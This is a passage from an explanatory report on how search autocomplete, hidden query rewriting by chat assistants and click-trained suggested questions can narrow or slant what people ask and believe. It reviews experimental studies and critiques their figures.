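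The same approach worked in a chatbot. The researchers asked 793 people to find out how age affects mental abilities. Half used a chatbot instructed to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and half used one instructed to cover several perspectives in the same number of words. People who used the second chatbot ended up with a view of ageing that was 0.58 points more favourable, and found the answers just as useful.

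These studies measured whether beliefs changed, but not whether they became more accurate. Leung and Urminsky point out that broader results could expose some people to misinformation they would otherwise have missed, and that they don't help someone who only wants a specific fact, such as the Eiffel Tower's opening hours. They also expect broader results to have less effect on people with strong views. Another problem is that the search engine replaced people's words without telling them, so the broader results answered a question they had not asked.

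Some commercial products already do this. When Leung and Urminsky tried the AI-assisted version of Bing, it changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons", but it did not do so consistently. A further study found that people's beliefs about caffeine still depended on the slant of their Bing query.

### Searching to check a false story

People often search to check whether something they have read is true. Even if they have no slant of their own, using the story's words can slant their search. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments on this kind of searching in the United States for *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They picked popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, and used the most common verdict of six professional fact-checkers to decide which were false or misleading.

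In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged some participants to search online before judging the articles. This raised the share of false articles that people rated as true by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19 per cent. In the next three experiments, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again, and belief in false articles rose by 6.6 to 7.1 points. One of these used the same articles three to six months later, after corrections had time to appear, and another used only articles about COVID-19. In the second experiment, 17.6 per cent of those who had correctly called an article false switched to true after searching, while only 5.8 per cent of those who had wrongly called it true switched to false.

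In the fifth experiment, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and Google's top ten results. Belief in false articles rose by 10.7 points. The rise was clear among people whose results included at least 10 per cent unreliable news sites, and absent among people who saw only very reliable ones. The researchers did not assign people to reliable or unreliable results, so some of this gap may reflect differences between the searchers.

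The words people searched for strongly affected what they found. When someone pasted in the headline or web address of a false article, 77 per cent of searches returned at least one unreliable news site, compared with 21 per cent of other searches. Not counting the original article, the figures were 57 and 18 per cent. One article warned of an "engineered famine". An unreliable site appeared in 63 per cent of searches that included that phrase, but in none that used "famine" without "engineered" before it. Aslett and colleagues explain this by data voids, which are topics or phrases on which reliable publishers have written little or nothing, so a search finds mainly pages that repeat the claim.

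Pasted headlines and addresses made up only about 9 per cent of searches, but borrowing only some of a headline's words also seems to matter. *Query Smarter, Trust Better* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) used data from the fifth experiment to examine 765 searches about false articles. People rejected the article after 411 of these searches and believed it after 354. The searches of people who believed the article shared more words with its headline, and the overlap stayed high from one search to the next. Among people who rejected it, the overlap started lower and fell. The people who rejected it also searched slightly more often, 1.82 times on average against 1.53, and later searches tended to return better sources.

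Elsweiler and colleagues conclude that how people search matters more than whether they search. The data fit this conclusion, but people who already doubt an article may be more likely both to search with different words and to reject the article. The researchers also added hints to the interface to teach people to search better, but these had only a limited effect.

Aslett and colleagues found that searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth, and especially in true articles from little-known or low-quality sources. People may take any second page on a story as confirmation. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a smaller study, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching the internet, but they had rated the videos low to begin with, so they may have been looking for reasons to reject them.

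Neither Aslett and colleagues nor Elsweiler and colleagues report which suggestions people saw while typing, but autocomplete could plausibly make the problem worse. Suggestions based on past searches might include "engineered famine" when somebody has typed only "engineered f", because most people who search for that phrase have presumably seen it in the story.

### The claim of a 90/10 split

Epstein's fifth experiment tested whether search suggestions could affect how people vote. His team recruited 340 Americans who knew little about Australian politics and gave them short biographies of Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election. Participants said whom they would vote for, used an imitation of Google called Kadoodle for up to 15 minutes, and then voted again. The 30 search results linked to real web pages.

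Three groups saw four suggestions about one of the candidates and had to click one. Clicking a positive suggestion led to results that began with the pages most favourable to that candidate. Clicking a negative one reversed the order, putting the pages most favourable to the rival first. A fourth group saw no suggestions and went straight to results that favoured one candidate.

| What people saw | People | Change in votes for the candidate | Result if the group began at 50/50 |
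|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions, favourable results first | 83 | +39.6% | 70/30 |
| Four positive suggestions | 91 | +48.9% | 74/26 |
| Four negative suggestions | 82 | −40.5% | 30/70 |
| Three positive, one negative | 84 | −7.5% (not significant) | 46/54 |

No group in the experiment moved further than about 74/26, but the team concluded that hiding negative suggestions for one candidate can turn an even split among undecided voters into more than 90/10. The team based this figure on a winning margin of 88.5 points, which it got by adding the first two rows, 39.6 and 48.9. Those are the shifts of two separate groups, one of which saw no suggestions at all.

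A fairer estimate compares the group that saw four positive suggestions with the group that saw three positive and one negative. The candidate would get about 74 per cent of the vote in the first case and 46 per cent in the second, a difference of 28 points, which would still be very large in a real election. However, the difference depends on the experiment's rule that every click on a negative suggestion led to results biased against the candidate. A real search for "Gillard scandal" might bring up accusations, denials and a newspaper's account of both. The suggestions alone seem to have added little, because the group that saw none shifted about as much as the group that saw four positive ones. This agrees with Leung and Urminsky's finding that search terms did not change beliefs when everyone saw the same results.

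Another reason for caution is that the participants knew very little about the candidates. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average familiarity was 1.4 for Abbott and 1.2 for Gillard, and few Americans knew that little about Clinton and Trump. The researchers reply that they wanted undecided voters because campaigns compete for them. They accept that less-informed voters are easier to sway, but say that biased search results also swayed better-informed voters in earlier experiments.

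The experiment also took place in one sitting, with a vote minutes after the reading. Epstein's team argues that this understates the danger, because real voters may meet the same bias hundreds of times. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, present evidence that repeated exposure to similarly biased content produces larger and larger shifts. That doesn't settle how much of the effect would last until election day among the news, advertisements and arguments that voters also meet. The team responds that rival campaigns can cancel each other out, but nobody is in a position to counter a search engine.

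Kadoodle also differed from a real search box because people had to click a suggestion and could study the list for as long as they liked. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that real suggestions are usually on screen for only a fraction of a second. Of the people who saw suggestions, 37 per cent seemed to notice that the search results were biased. The researchers respond that mixing in an occasional result for the other side makes bias much harder to detect, as they found in earlier work. They did not ask whether anyone noticed bias in the suggestions.

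Most of this evidence comes from Epstein and his colleagues. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018), which had co-authors from outside Epstein's institute, repeated the work on biased results with 3,600 participants in 39 countries. Voting preferences shifted by 39 per cent, almost exactly as much as before. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all* (Epstein and Li, 2024) found similar shifts on a wide range of topics. These studies make the effect of biased results more credible, but Epstein is an author of both, and they concern the order of results rather than autocomplete suggestions.

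The preprint also estimates that biased suggestions and results together might have moved between 1.48 million and 2 million votes to Clinton in 2016. That estimate depends on two assumptions that have little support. The first is that Google consistently hid negative suggestions for her over several months while showing them for Trump, and the second is that real voters responded much as people did in the experiments.

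### Whether people notice a slant

People could resist a slanted suggestion if they recognised it. In *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content*, Serrano, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) asked 122 Spanish speakers how far they agreed with statements about men and women, on a scale from 1 to 5. Half the statements in the main questionnaires came from Google's autocomplete, such as "Men suppress their feelings". The researchers wrote the other half to describe well-established facts, such as women tending to hold fewer positions of power.

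When participants knew nothing about where the statements came from, their median rating was 3 for Google's completions and 4 for the factual statements. Telling them that some of the statements were AI-generated, without saying which, did not significantly change how much they agreed with the completions or how quickly they responded to them. It made them about 0.3 seconds slower on the factual statements, which they may have been mistakenly checking for signs of AI.

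Serrano and colleagues suggest that people may examine AI-generated content less closely than human writing. The experiment only weakly supports this, because participants did not know which statements the label applied to and were already less inclined to agree with the completions. The lower agreement also does not prove that they noticed a bias, since they may just have found the established facts more convincing. Someone using a search box does not rate a suggestion as true or false, so the resident could think "near drinking water" a little alarmist and still click it to see what comes up.

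People interviewed about autocomplete saw its suggestions as the output of an opaque system, not as a neutral route to information, according to Information Matters' *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026). Many wanted to block or mute suggestions themselves, or to filter out particular words, as they can on social media. Those tools would help with suggestions that people find offensive, but less with reasonable-looking ones that narrow the question.

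## How assistants rewrite a question before answering it

Unlike autocomplete, which suggests words before a person sends a question, a chat assistant rewrites the question afterwards, sometimes without showing the new wording. Engineers do this because long conversational messages make poor search queries, and rewriting them helps some search systems find much better pages. Rewriting can also remove a doubt the person expressed or add an assumption they didn't make. The clearest experiment on hidden rewriting used image generators and found that the rewriting left people further from what they were trying to make.

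### From a message to a set of searches

Suppose the resident sends the assistant a fuller message: "My neighbour says fracking will ruin our wells, but I'm not sure that's true if they do it properly. Is it safe to let them drill near us?" She reports a claim, doubts it, and attaches a condition ("if they do it properly"). She also assumes the town can refuse ("let them"). Earlier in the conversation, she mentioned where she lives and which company has applied for the permit.

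The assistant first decides whether to search. If it doesn't, it answers from what it learned in training, and no search query replaces her wording. If it does, it may follow the steps below, though a real assistant can combine or skip steps. The results in the table are invented.

| Step | A possible result | What happens to her question |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving references | "Them" becomes the company's name and "us" becomes the town's | Keeps everything and adds a name and a place |
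| Compressing the message | "fracking well water contamination" plus the town's name | Drops her doubt, her condition and the idea that the town can refuse |
| Expanding it with new terms | Adds "hydraulic fracturing", "groundwater" and "methane" | Adds technical words and a pollutant she never mentioned |
| Inventing an answer passage | "Faulty well casings can let methane into drinking water" | Adds an answer before the search has found any evidence |
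| Fan-out | Separate searches on groundwater studies, drilling rules and earthquakes | Partly restores her condition through the search on rules, and adds earthquakes |
| Searching again | "methane water wells lawsuit", after an early result mentions a lawsuit | Narrows the question to cases where something went wrong |

Compression does the most damage here. The neighbour's claim, which she doubted, has become the subject of the search.

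*A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) describes Query2doc, a method in which a language model writes a passage that answers the query and the system adds it to the query before searching. Even an incorrect passage can help, because pages that answer the question are likely to share its vocabulary. But that vocabulary can also slant the results. For a query about drilling safety, a passage about faulty casings would favour pages about accidents, while one about well-regulated drilling would favour more reassuring pages.

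The model that writes the final answer normally still has the resident's original message, so it can return to her doubt and her condition. But its evidence comes only from its training and the pages the rewritten queries found.

*WeFair* (2026), a paper on personalised rewriting in short-video search, distinguishes additions that the user's history doesn't support from additions that it supports but that change what the user is looking for. In its example, a person who has recently been watching videos of people eating searches for "crepe cake". Adding "eating videos" fits the recent viewing. Adding "how to make" has some support, because the person watched recipe tutorials longer ago, but it changes the task. Adding a dairy-free requirement has no support. If the resident had once asked the assistant about asthma, a search for "fracking asthma" would be the second kind of mistake, because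 it would draw on something true about her but miss the question about wells.

When a rewrite changes the meaning of a question, the mistake is hard to spot because the rewrite looks like a tidier version of the original. In an example from *Fishing for Answers* (2025), someone who had left a company three years earlier asked whether they could still recover their housing fund contributions. The model searched for regulations on time limits for withdrawals after resignation. It found pages about standard withdrawals and missed the legal provisions on recovering contributions from a former employer.

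### What four chatbots search for

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what commercial assistants do with real messages. The researchers recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who obtained their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them. The 171,264 conversations include many of the queries the assistants sent to search engines, so the researchers could compare these with what people had typed. ChatGPT accounts for about half the users and 84 per cent of the conversations.

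The assistants searched the web in about 6 per cent of exchanges, and the share rose over time. When they searched, the median number of queries per message ranged from two on Claude to four on Grok, and some messages led to many more than ten. ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several queries at once, a method called fan-out, while Claude sent one at a time and could use the results to write the next.

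Nearly 80 per cent of the users' messages had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. People typing into a search engine typically use two to four terms. The resident's message has 28 words, so a ten-word query would omit at least 18 of them. Amani and colleagues measured how long the queries were, where their terms came from and how specific they were, but not how often they kept a doubt or a condition. The losses in the table above are therefore plausible, but nobody has counted them.

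The researchers traced about 30 per cent of the terms in the first round of searches to the latest message and 80 per cent to the conversation history, so some terms must have been counted in both. An earlier remark can therefore shape a search that the user considers a new question. A small share of the terms appeared in neither the conversation nor the search results, so they presumably came from the model's training. That share grew in later rounds. The researchers caution that they cannot always tell whether a term came from a page or from the model's training.

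Later queries also became more specific, with more exact dates, places and names. Amani and colleagues write that these queries increasingly used information from earlier search results, but their breakdown by product shows this mainly for Grok. On ChatGPT and Claude, search results contributed little to later queries, and most new terms still came from the conversation.

The researchers also took 1,000 messages from the donated ChatGPT conversations and sent all of them to one model from each company. ChatGPT had originally searched the web in response to half of these messages. GPT-5.3-chat searched in response to 140, DeepSeek-v4-flash to 584, Grok-4.3 to 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 825. So whether a question gets rewritten for a search depends heavily on which model receives it.

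Part of the difference comes from the written instructions companies give their models about when to search. The researchers tested this with reverse-engineered copies of OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI's o4-mini searched in response to 634 of the messages with its own instructions and 478 with those for GPT-5.3-chat. Giving GPT-5.3-chat o4-mini's instructions only raised its count from 140 to 169, so most of the gap between these two comes from the models themselves.

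Searching more often did not reliably produce better answers. The researchers had each model answer again, with search turned off, the messages it had chosen to search for. GPT-5.3-chat's score for factual accuracy fell from 3.50 to 2.81 out of 5. Claude's rose slightly, from 3.29 to 3.41, although its answers became less complete. Another AI model gave these scores. In a check of 30 answers, its accuracy scores were within one point of human scores only 67 per cent of the time, so small differences deserve little weight.

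Users who check an assistant's sources see only some of the results its queries returned. ChatGPT collected about 43 results per searched message and cited roughly 13 per cent of them. Grok cited less than 2 per cent. Across ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 per cent of the claims in answers matched pages that the assistant had found but not cited. If a rewritten query was skewed towards accidents, users might not be able to tell from the citations.

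### Why engineers rewrite queries

The strongest argument for rewriting is that people and documents often use different words for the same thing. A search engine that matches words will miss a page on "hydraulic fracturing" if the query contains only "drilling".

Bigdeli and colleagues compared ten rewriting methods under identical conditions on nine test collections, covering web search, science, finance, news and other subjects. They scored the results with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten. On a set of web queries from 2019, Query2doc raised a keyword search engine's score from 0.506 to 0.687, a very large gain, without changing the search engine itself.

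The gains mostly disappeared with newer search technology. One system, which compares the meanings of queries and documents, improved only from 0.702 to 0.728 on the same queries. Another, which adds related words on its own, fell from 0.731 to 0.700. On that second system, none of the ten methods beat the users' original words when averaged over all nine collections. The benefit of rewriting in a commercial assistant therefore depends on the search engine it uses. The queries that Amani and colleagues recorded are too short to contain an invented passage, but a search engine could add one after receiving the query.

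Rewriting can also make a good query worse. Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, told a small language model to make queries clearer and add relevant context while preserving the original intent. Search quality fell by 9 per cent for questions about personal finance and did not change for scientific claims. It rose by 5.1 per cent for questions about COVID-19, but with only 50 of those questions, the gain may be due to chance.

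The rewrites that helped usually replaced an unusual term with a standard one, such as "2019-nCOV" with "COVID-19". The failures resemble the changes to the resident's question:

- "Taking over payments", a question about personal finance, became a question about e-commerce platforms.
- A question about the paper version of tax form 1099 became one about a particular variant, the 1099-NEC.
- A question about whether it was possible to transfer stock into a retirement account became one about how to "rollover" the stock. The relevant document used only the word "transfer", and its score went from perfect to zero.

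The last rewrite also changes the user's question from whether the transfer is possible to how to do it, which presupposes that it is possible.

In one of Kotte's search systems, 35 per cent of the finance queries did worse after rewriting, 19 per cent did better and the rest barely changed. When Kotte told the model to preserve technical terms and add no new constraints, 24 per cent of the queries did worse, compared with 42 per cent when the model was free to expand and clarify. Engineers can therefore reduce the damage without giving up rewriting, but even choosing the better version of every finance query would have raised the score only from 0.50 to 0.53.

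Fan-out involves a similar trade-off. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (2026) explains that different versions of a query can find different relevant documents, but some versions stray from what the user meant. It proposes judging the documents against the original query and giving less weight to versions that bring in poor ones. In *ReFormeR*, Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026) also keep the original query and attach the rewrite to it. They had a language model study 10,000 rewrites that put a relevant document first and sort the changes into ten patterns. Several are clarifications, but others have names such as "contextual restriction", "purpose specification" and "conceptual shift". These names suggest that a rewrite can get a perfect score while changing the scope or purpose of a query.

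All these scores depend on judgments about which documents are relevant. Those judgments are enough to detect a rewrite that strays into e-commerce, but probably not one that turns "is fracking safe?" into "fracking dangers", because a page about the dangers is relevant to both. Better retrieval scores are good evidence that rewriting finds pages on the right subject, but little evidence of whether it keeps a question balanced.

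### Hidden rewriting when the goal is known

Testing whether a rewrite respects someone's intention requires knowing that intention. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) therefore gave people a picture to copy. In December 2023, they showed each participant one of 15 images and asked for at least ten written prompts to make an image generator reproduce it. Participants earned $4, and the best fifth earned another $8, which gave people good reason to aim for a close match. The analysis covers 1,893 people.

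The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three systems without telling them which:

- DALL-E 2, an older image generator from OpenAI that used their prompts directly.
- DALL-E 3, a newer one, with a hidden instruction to leave their prompts unchanged.
- DALL-E 3 with its default settings, under which the language model GPT-4 rewrote each prompt out of sight before the generator received it.

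The researchers measured success with a neural network that represents each picture as a list of numbers, so that similar pictures have similar lists. They generated ten images from every prompt and averaged their similarity to the target. People whose prompts went to DALL-E 3 largely unchanged scored 0.0164 higher than the DALL-E 2 group, but the gain was only 0.0069 for those whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote. Rewriting erased 58 per cent of the newer model's advantage (95 per cent confidence interval 40 to 76 per cent).

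The effect is smaller than the percentage makes it sound. The newer model's whole advantage was small, about 0.19 standard deviations, and rewriting lowered people's results by about 0.11. Some prompts in the comparison group also changed despite the instruction to leave them alone, so the true reduction may be somewhat larger.

The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added unnecessary details or subtly altered what people meant. The rewriting was supposed to improve the images. Extra detail might well do that for someone who types "a cosy kitchen" with nothing particular in mind, but it does not help someone who needs to match the kitchen in a photograph.

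Rewriting may also have made it harder for people to learn how to write prompts. When Jahani and colleagues ran prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, they got only about half of the newer model's advantage. The other half came from people adapting their prompts after seeing what the newer model could do, and their prompts were 24 per cent longer on average. When a hidden rewriter changes people's prompts, they are adapting to results from words they did not write. The experiment can't separate this problem from the direct damage done by each rewrite, but both would affect someone learning how to ask a chatbot a question.

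The 58 per cent figure does not carry over to text. The study covers one pair of image generators and a rewriting model from 2023, and Jahani and colleagues call for further research on text and other tasks. A factual question such as "when does the permit hearing start?" has something like a target, because an answer can be right or wrong. But the resident has not fully decided what she wants to know, so nobody can measure how far a rewritten query is from her intention. She might even prefer the rewritten question if she saw it. Still, the experiment shows that a system designed to improve results in general can work against what a particular person wants, and it is reasonable to expect the same of a chat assistant. A person asking an open question would have no target image to compare with the result, and so might not notice the mismatch.

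### When the slant is the user's own

When an assistant answers a question without rewriting it, the user's framing can carry over into the answer, even if the evidence stays the same. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models summaries of clinical trials and asked paired questions, such as whether a treatment works and whether it does not work. Both questions in a pair came with the same summaries, so any difference in the answers had to come from the wording or chance.

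To estimate how much the answers varied by chance, the researchers also asked the positive question twice. The two answers reached the same conclusion in 76.2 per cent of cases. When one question was positive and the other negative, they agreed in 72.0 per cent. This gap of 4.2 percentage points is statistically clear but small compared with the 23.8 per cent of cases in which the models reached different conclusions on the same question. The gap grew in longer conversations in which the user kept pressing one view. It was about the same for technical and plain language.

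*FramingQA* (2026) found similar sensitivity to framing in nine open models on questions about law, medicine, finance and simulated robots. A model could do well on each version of a question separately and still change its answer when only the framing changed.

Good evidence can reduce the problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested models on health questions worded in three ways. One version presupposed the correct answer, one was neutral and one presupposed the wrong answer, for instance by saying that a doctor had recommended a treatment that doesn't work. The table shows how often GPT-4.1's answers to 27 general health questions agreed with the medical evidence.

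| What the model received with the question | Presupposes the correct answer | Neutral | Presupposes the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 92.5% | 88.9% | 66.7% |
| One helpful document | 97.4% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| One harmful document | 50.9% | 37.7% | 32.6% |

A wrong presupposition lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 22 percentage points compared with the neutral question when the model had no document, and by about five when it had a helpful one. A harmful document lowered the score more than any wording did. The figures without documents are imprecise because they come from so few questions. On questions about COVID-19, the slant made no clear difference to GPT-4.1, and the researchers suggest that the model's training may have prepared it better for false claims about the pandemic.

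These results suggest that rewriting could correct a slanted question as well as create one. If a user says that their doctor recommends zinc in pregnancy and asks how it works, an assistant could search for trials of zinc in pregnancy. That neutral query might return a helpful document where the user's words would return a page selling supplements. Some products already attempt this, including the AI-assisted Bing that Leung and Urminsky tried. But neither Yun and colleagues nor Amirshahi and colleagues tested it, because both chose the documents in advance instead of retrieving them with a query.

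Even a neutral search would not completely remove the slant, because the model still reads the user's original message when it writes the answer. Yun and colleagues found that wording still had an effect when the evidence was identical. Users can also have good reason not to want a neutral rewrite. Someone preparing to speak against the permit, for instance, may want the strongest case against it. Showing users the rewritten query would at least let them see what changed.

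None of these experiments measured whether an assistant's rewriting changes what people believe. Amani and colleagues list persuasion and behavioural influence among the effects they did not analyse, and Jahani and colleagues measured only pictures. The studies of slanted questions examined what models wrote, but did not test how the answers affected readers' opinions. The closest evidence is Leung and Urminsky's search engine, which shifted beliefs by broadening people's queries. However, the researchers chose a replacement they knew would balance the results, and people read search results instead of a finished answer. An assistant's rewrites might lean one way for some users and the opposite way for others. If so, a comparison of average opinions could miss changes in individual opinions.

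## Suggested next questions and opening prompts

A suggested question enters the conversation only if the user clicks it. If the resident clicks "How can residents object to a drilling permit?" under the assistant's answer, the conversation continues as though she had written the question herself. Unlike with autocomplete, she doesn't have to type anything first.

Conversation starters appear around an empty chat box, and follow-up options appear below an answer. Google's results pages have a "People also ask" box, which lists questions related to a search. In TechMagic's design guide *Follow-ups*, Reddit's assistant lists its options under "Related", Zoom's puts them in a collapsible panel, and Perplexity's uses the title "People also ask". When a language model writes the questions, people may never have asked them.

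### Writing in the user's voice

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Over Clicks*, published the prompts they wrote for a shopping assistant at Alibaba's international division. The general prompt tells a model to identify what the user wants and write three options to click, following one of three rules:

- If the message is unclear, infer three questions the user probably has.
- If the intention is clear but broad, narrow it by asking about details or next steps.
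- If the intention is clear and specific, broaden it with complementary, alternative or exploratory questions.

The options must be written from the user's perspective. A second prompt, for product recommendations, requires the first person and rules out anything that sounds like the assistant talking. In its example, the user types "Buy something", and one of the three options is "I'm buying a gift for a friend. Any suggestions?", although the user hadn't mentioned a gift or a friend.

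Under these rules, "is it safe to let them drill near us?" would probably count as clear but broad, so the resident would get narrower questions, perhaps about wells or noise. If she asked about methane in wells instead, she would get broader ones. The model determines whether the suggestions narrow or widen her inquiry, although she can ignore them and type her own question.

### Training on clicks

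A company can launch the feature with only a prompt, then train the model on what users click. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Clicks to Preference* how ByteDance did this for its assistant Cici. Their stated aim is to maximise the chance that a user clicks any of three suggestions. They first trained the model on 100,000 examples derived from click logs. They then trained a second model, called a reward model, on 950,000 pairs of suggestions, one clicked and one ignored, to predict which of two a user would prefer. Finally, they had the suggestion model generate lists and trained it towards those that scored well.

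Users tend to click the first suggestion, as they do with autocomplete, so the team kept only cases in which someone had skipped an earlier suggestion and clicked a later one. Even then, the reward model identified the clicked suggestion only about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The team added scores for variety, length, safety and general quality.

In a week-long live test, the version trained partly on clicks drew 34 per cent more clicks than the original. Reviewers also found about 80 more useful suggestions in it across 100 test conversations, so this training did not make the suggestions worse.

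In *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search*, Min, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of the suggestion model for Baidu's assistant and showed the effect of making clicks the only goal.

| What the model learned from | Change in clicks | Relevance score | Variety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary query logs | – | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| Actual clicks | −1.4% | 80.9 | 83.9 |
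| Predicted clicks | +60.2% | 91.2 | 65.7 |
| Predicted clicks and variety (full system) | +70.4% | 94.6 | 86.0 |

Clicks were too erratic to learn from, so Min and colleagues trained a model to predict them and used its predictions instead. Clicks then rose by 60 per cent and the suggestions became more relevant, but much less varied, so the resident might see three versions of a question about poisoned water. The researchers explain that suggestions with high click rates often follow similar patterns.

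Adding a reward for variety restored it, and the full system drew even more clicks. A company can therefore have a commercial reason to offer a broader list. The variety score only compares suggestions within one list, though, so a system could score well while showing every user the same three questions.

### Training on quality

Sun and colleagues argue that clicks are the wrong target for a new product. It has too few of them to learn from, and people may click a suggestion that the assistant can't answer or that rests on a false premise. They used clicked suggestions only for a first round of training. After that, a language model scored each suggestion on three qualities:

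- Answerability: the question is within the assistant's scope.
- Factuality: it contains nothing impossible, such as an iPhone 15 for one Philippine peso.
- Information gain: it adds something to what the user has already asked.

The system multiplies the three scores, so a suggestion that gets zero on one gets zero overall. All three suggestions passed every check for 36.7 per cent of test queries with the untrained model and 86.1 per cent after training. A language model did this checking too, and it agreed with human reviewers on about 90 per cent of a sample.

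The scoring instructions define "quality" narrowly. They count a question about Xiaomi routers under 2,500 pesos that support Wi-Fi 6 as a good follow-up to "I want to buy a router," even though the model added the brand, budget and technical standard. A shopper can easily correct these details, but applying the same rule to a civic question would reward a suggestion for adding assumptions the resident hadn't made.

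It is sensible to suggest only questions the assistant can answer, since users don't want to click on a suggestion and be told the assistant can't help. But people who rely on the suggestions will stay within subjects the assistant can handle, and may not find out what lies outside them. Bachrach and Baratz made a similar point about political issues that never come up.

The evidence from live use still consists of commercial measures. Compared with an earlier trained version, the system increased chat activity by 6.81 per cent, orders by 8.47 per cent and the value of goods sold by 12.81 per cent. Sun and colleagues did not ask users whether the suggested questions had been worth asking.

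### Icebreaker and the first message

An assistant suggesting an opening prompt has no earlier question in the conversation to build on. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that roughly 20 per cent of users of a large ByteDance assistant open it and leave without starting a conversation. The paper's system, Icebreaker, writes personalised starters in two steps.

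One system for suggesting questions first reads short summaries of the user's past conversations and picks out the interests most likely to draw that person in. It learned to do this from the topics people came back to in later sessions. A model then writes a short list of questions about those interests. Its training favours lists with a high predicted chance of a click, more conversations afterwards and a variety of topics.

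In one example, a user's history covers AI trends, anime, cosplay and translating a Latin philosophy article. Icebreaker suggests questions about anime conventions, an easy cosplay character, faster language models and anime films for the weekend. It ignores the philosophy article because it treats translation requests as noise. Across users, Icebreaker's starters covered more topics than those of the system it replaced, but they leaned towards easy subjects such as entertainment, psychology, and anime and games. The prompt used to create training examples also excludes medical topics and anything sensitive or negative. That is prudent for an unprompted greeting, but someone worried about the safety of her well water might not find a relevant question among the suggestions.

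In a live test lasting more than a month, clicks on starters rose by about 9.4 per cent, while the share of users who started a conversation rose by only 0.13 per cent. (The paper's abstract overstates its gains tenfold, because it prints per cent where the results table has per thousand.) Both figures are relative changes, given without the underlying click rate, so they don't show who the extra clicks came from. Some may have come from people who would otherwise have left, and others from people who would have typed their own question, which the starter then replaced.

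### Clickable questions and worthwhile ones

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that people often click an option that is good enough but not the best. In the invented example below, an assistant can show people like the resident three of four candidate questions. The middle column of figures shows what share of the people who clicked each question would later say it had been worth asking.

| Candidate question | Clicks per 100 viewers | Judged worth asking | Worthwhile questions per 100 viewers |
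|---|---|---|---|
| Which towns has fracking poisoned? | 12 | 15% | 1.8 |
| How can residents object to a drilling permit? | 9 | 40% | 3.6 |
| Can fracking cause earthquakes? | 8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| Who pays to seal the wells if the company goes bankrupt? | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |

A system that ranks by clicks leaves out the question about sealing the wells. For every 100 viewers, its list gets 29 clicks and leads to 7.4 worthwhile questions. Including the question about sealing the wells in place of the one about poisoned towns would cut clicks to 21 but raise the number of worthwhile questions to 8.8. The company's logs record clicks, but the company would have to ask people afterward to learn whether a question was worth asking.

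There are few public figures on how often people use suggested questions. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, told S&P Global (2024) that 40 per cent of questions have a follow-up. In a sales presentation for advertisers, the company said follow-ups made up 46 per cent of its American queries. Neither figure separates clicks on suggestions from follow-ups that people typed themselves.

In late 2024, Perplexity began testing sponsored follow-up questions in the United States. According to Search Engine Land's *Perplexity begins testing ads as sponsored follow-up questions*, the company labelled the questions as sponsored and wrote the answers itself. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI launches ad program with sponsored follow-up questions* gives the example "How can I use Indeed to enhance my job search?" The advertiser doesn't control the answer, but the question assumes that the reader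 will use Indeed.

### When the model asks the questions

The closest evidence on whether people value model-generated questions concerns questions that models ask users. In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) distinguish curiosity-oriented questions, such as "What assumptions are you making?", from routine ones, such as "Would you like me to continue?" In four public collections of conversations, between 17 and 26 per cent of the assistant questions they extracted were curiosity-oriented.

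The researchers also recruited 50 Americans, who gave 230 sets of judgments. For each set, participants compared three responses to a user's message: a direct answer, a routine question and a curiosity-oriented question. They usually preferred the direct answer and found it more natural, but more often chose the curiosity-oriented question when asked which would make them want to continue. They were more open to questions when the user wanted advice or help with creative work or research. Of 93 curiosity-oriented questions, 18 met the researchers' standard for being useful, 39 did not, and opinion was too divided to classify the other 36. The three responses always appeared in the same order, which may have affected the choices.

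A response that makes people want to continue is not necessarily the one they prefer. That is a problem for systems like Icebreaker, which count further conversations as a sign of success.

Borah and colleagues also examined how users replied in the real conversations. In the three collections of chats with models, users expressed curiosity 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points more often after a curiosity-oriented question than after a routine one. The researchers matched similar conversations, but users who received curiosity-oriented questions had already been writing longer messages, so some of them may have been more curious to begin with.

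A separate analysis followed conversations through five more user messages. In the first three, curiosity was slightly less common after curiosity-oriented questions. It was about equally common in the fourth and 1.4 points more common in the fifth. The researchers call this late rise encouraging, but all of these differences are compatible with zero. The conversations also come from older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

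An assistant that asks questions may affect people's thinking differently from one that offers suggestions. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, a 2025 experiment, people's ideas became more varied with an assistant that asked questions and less varied with one that made suggestions.

### People who don't have the words

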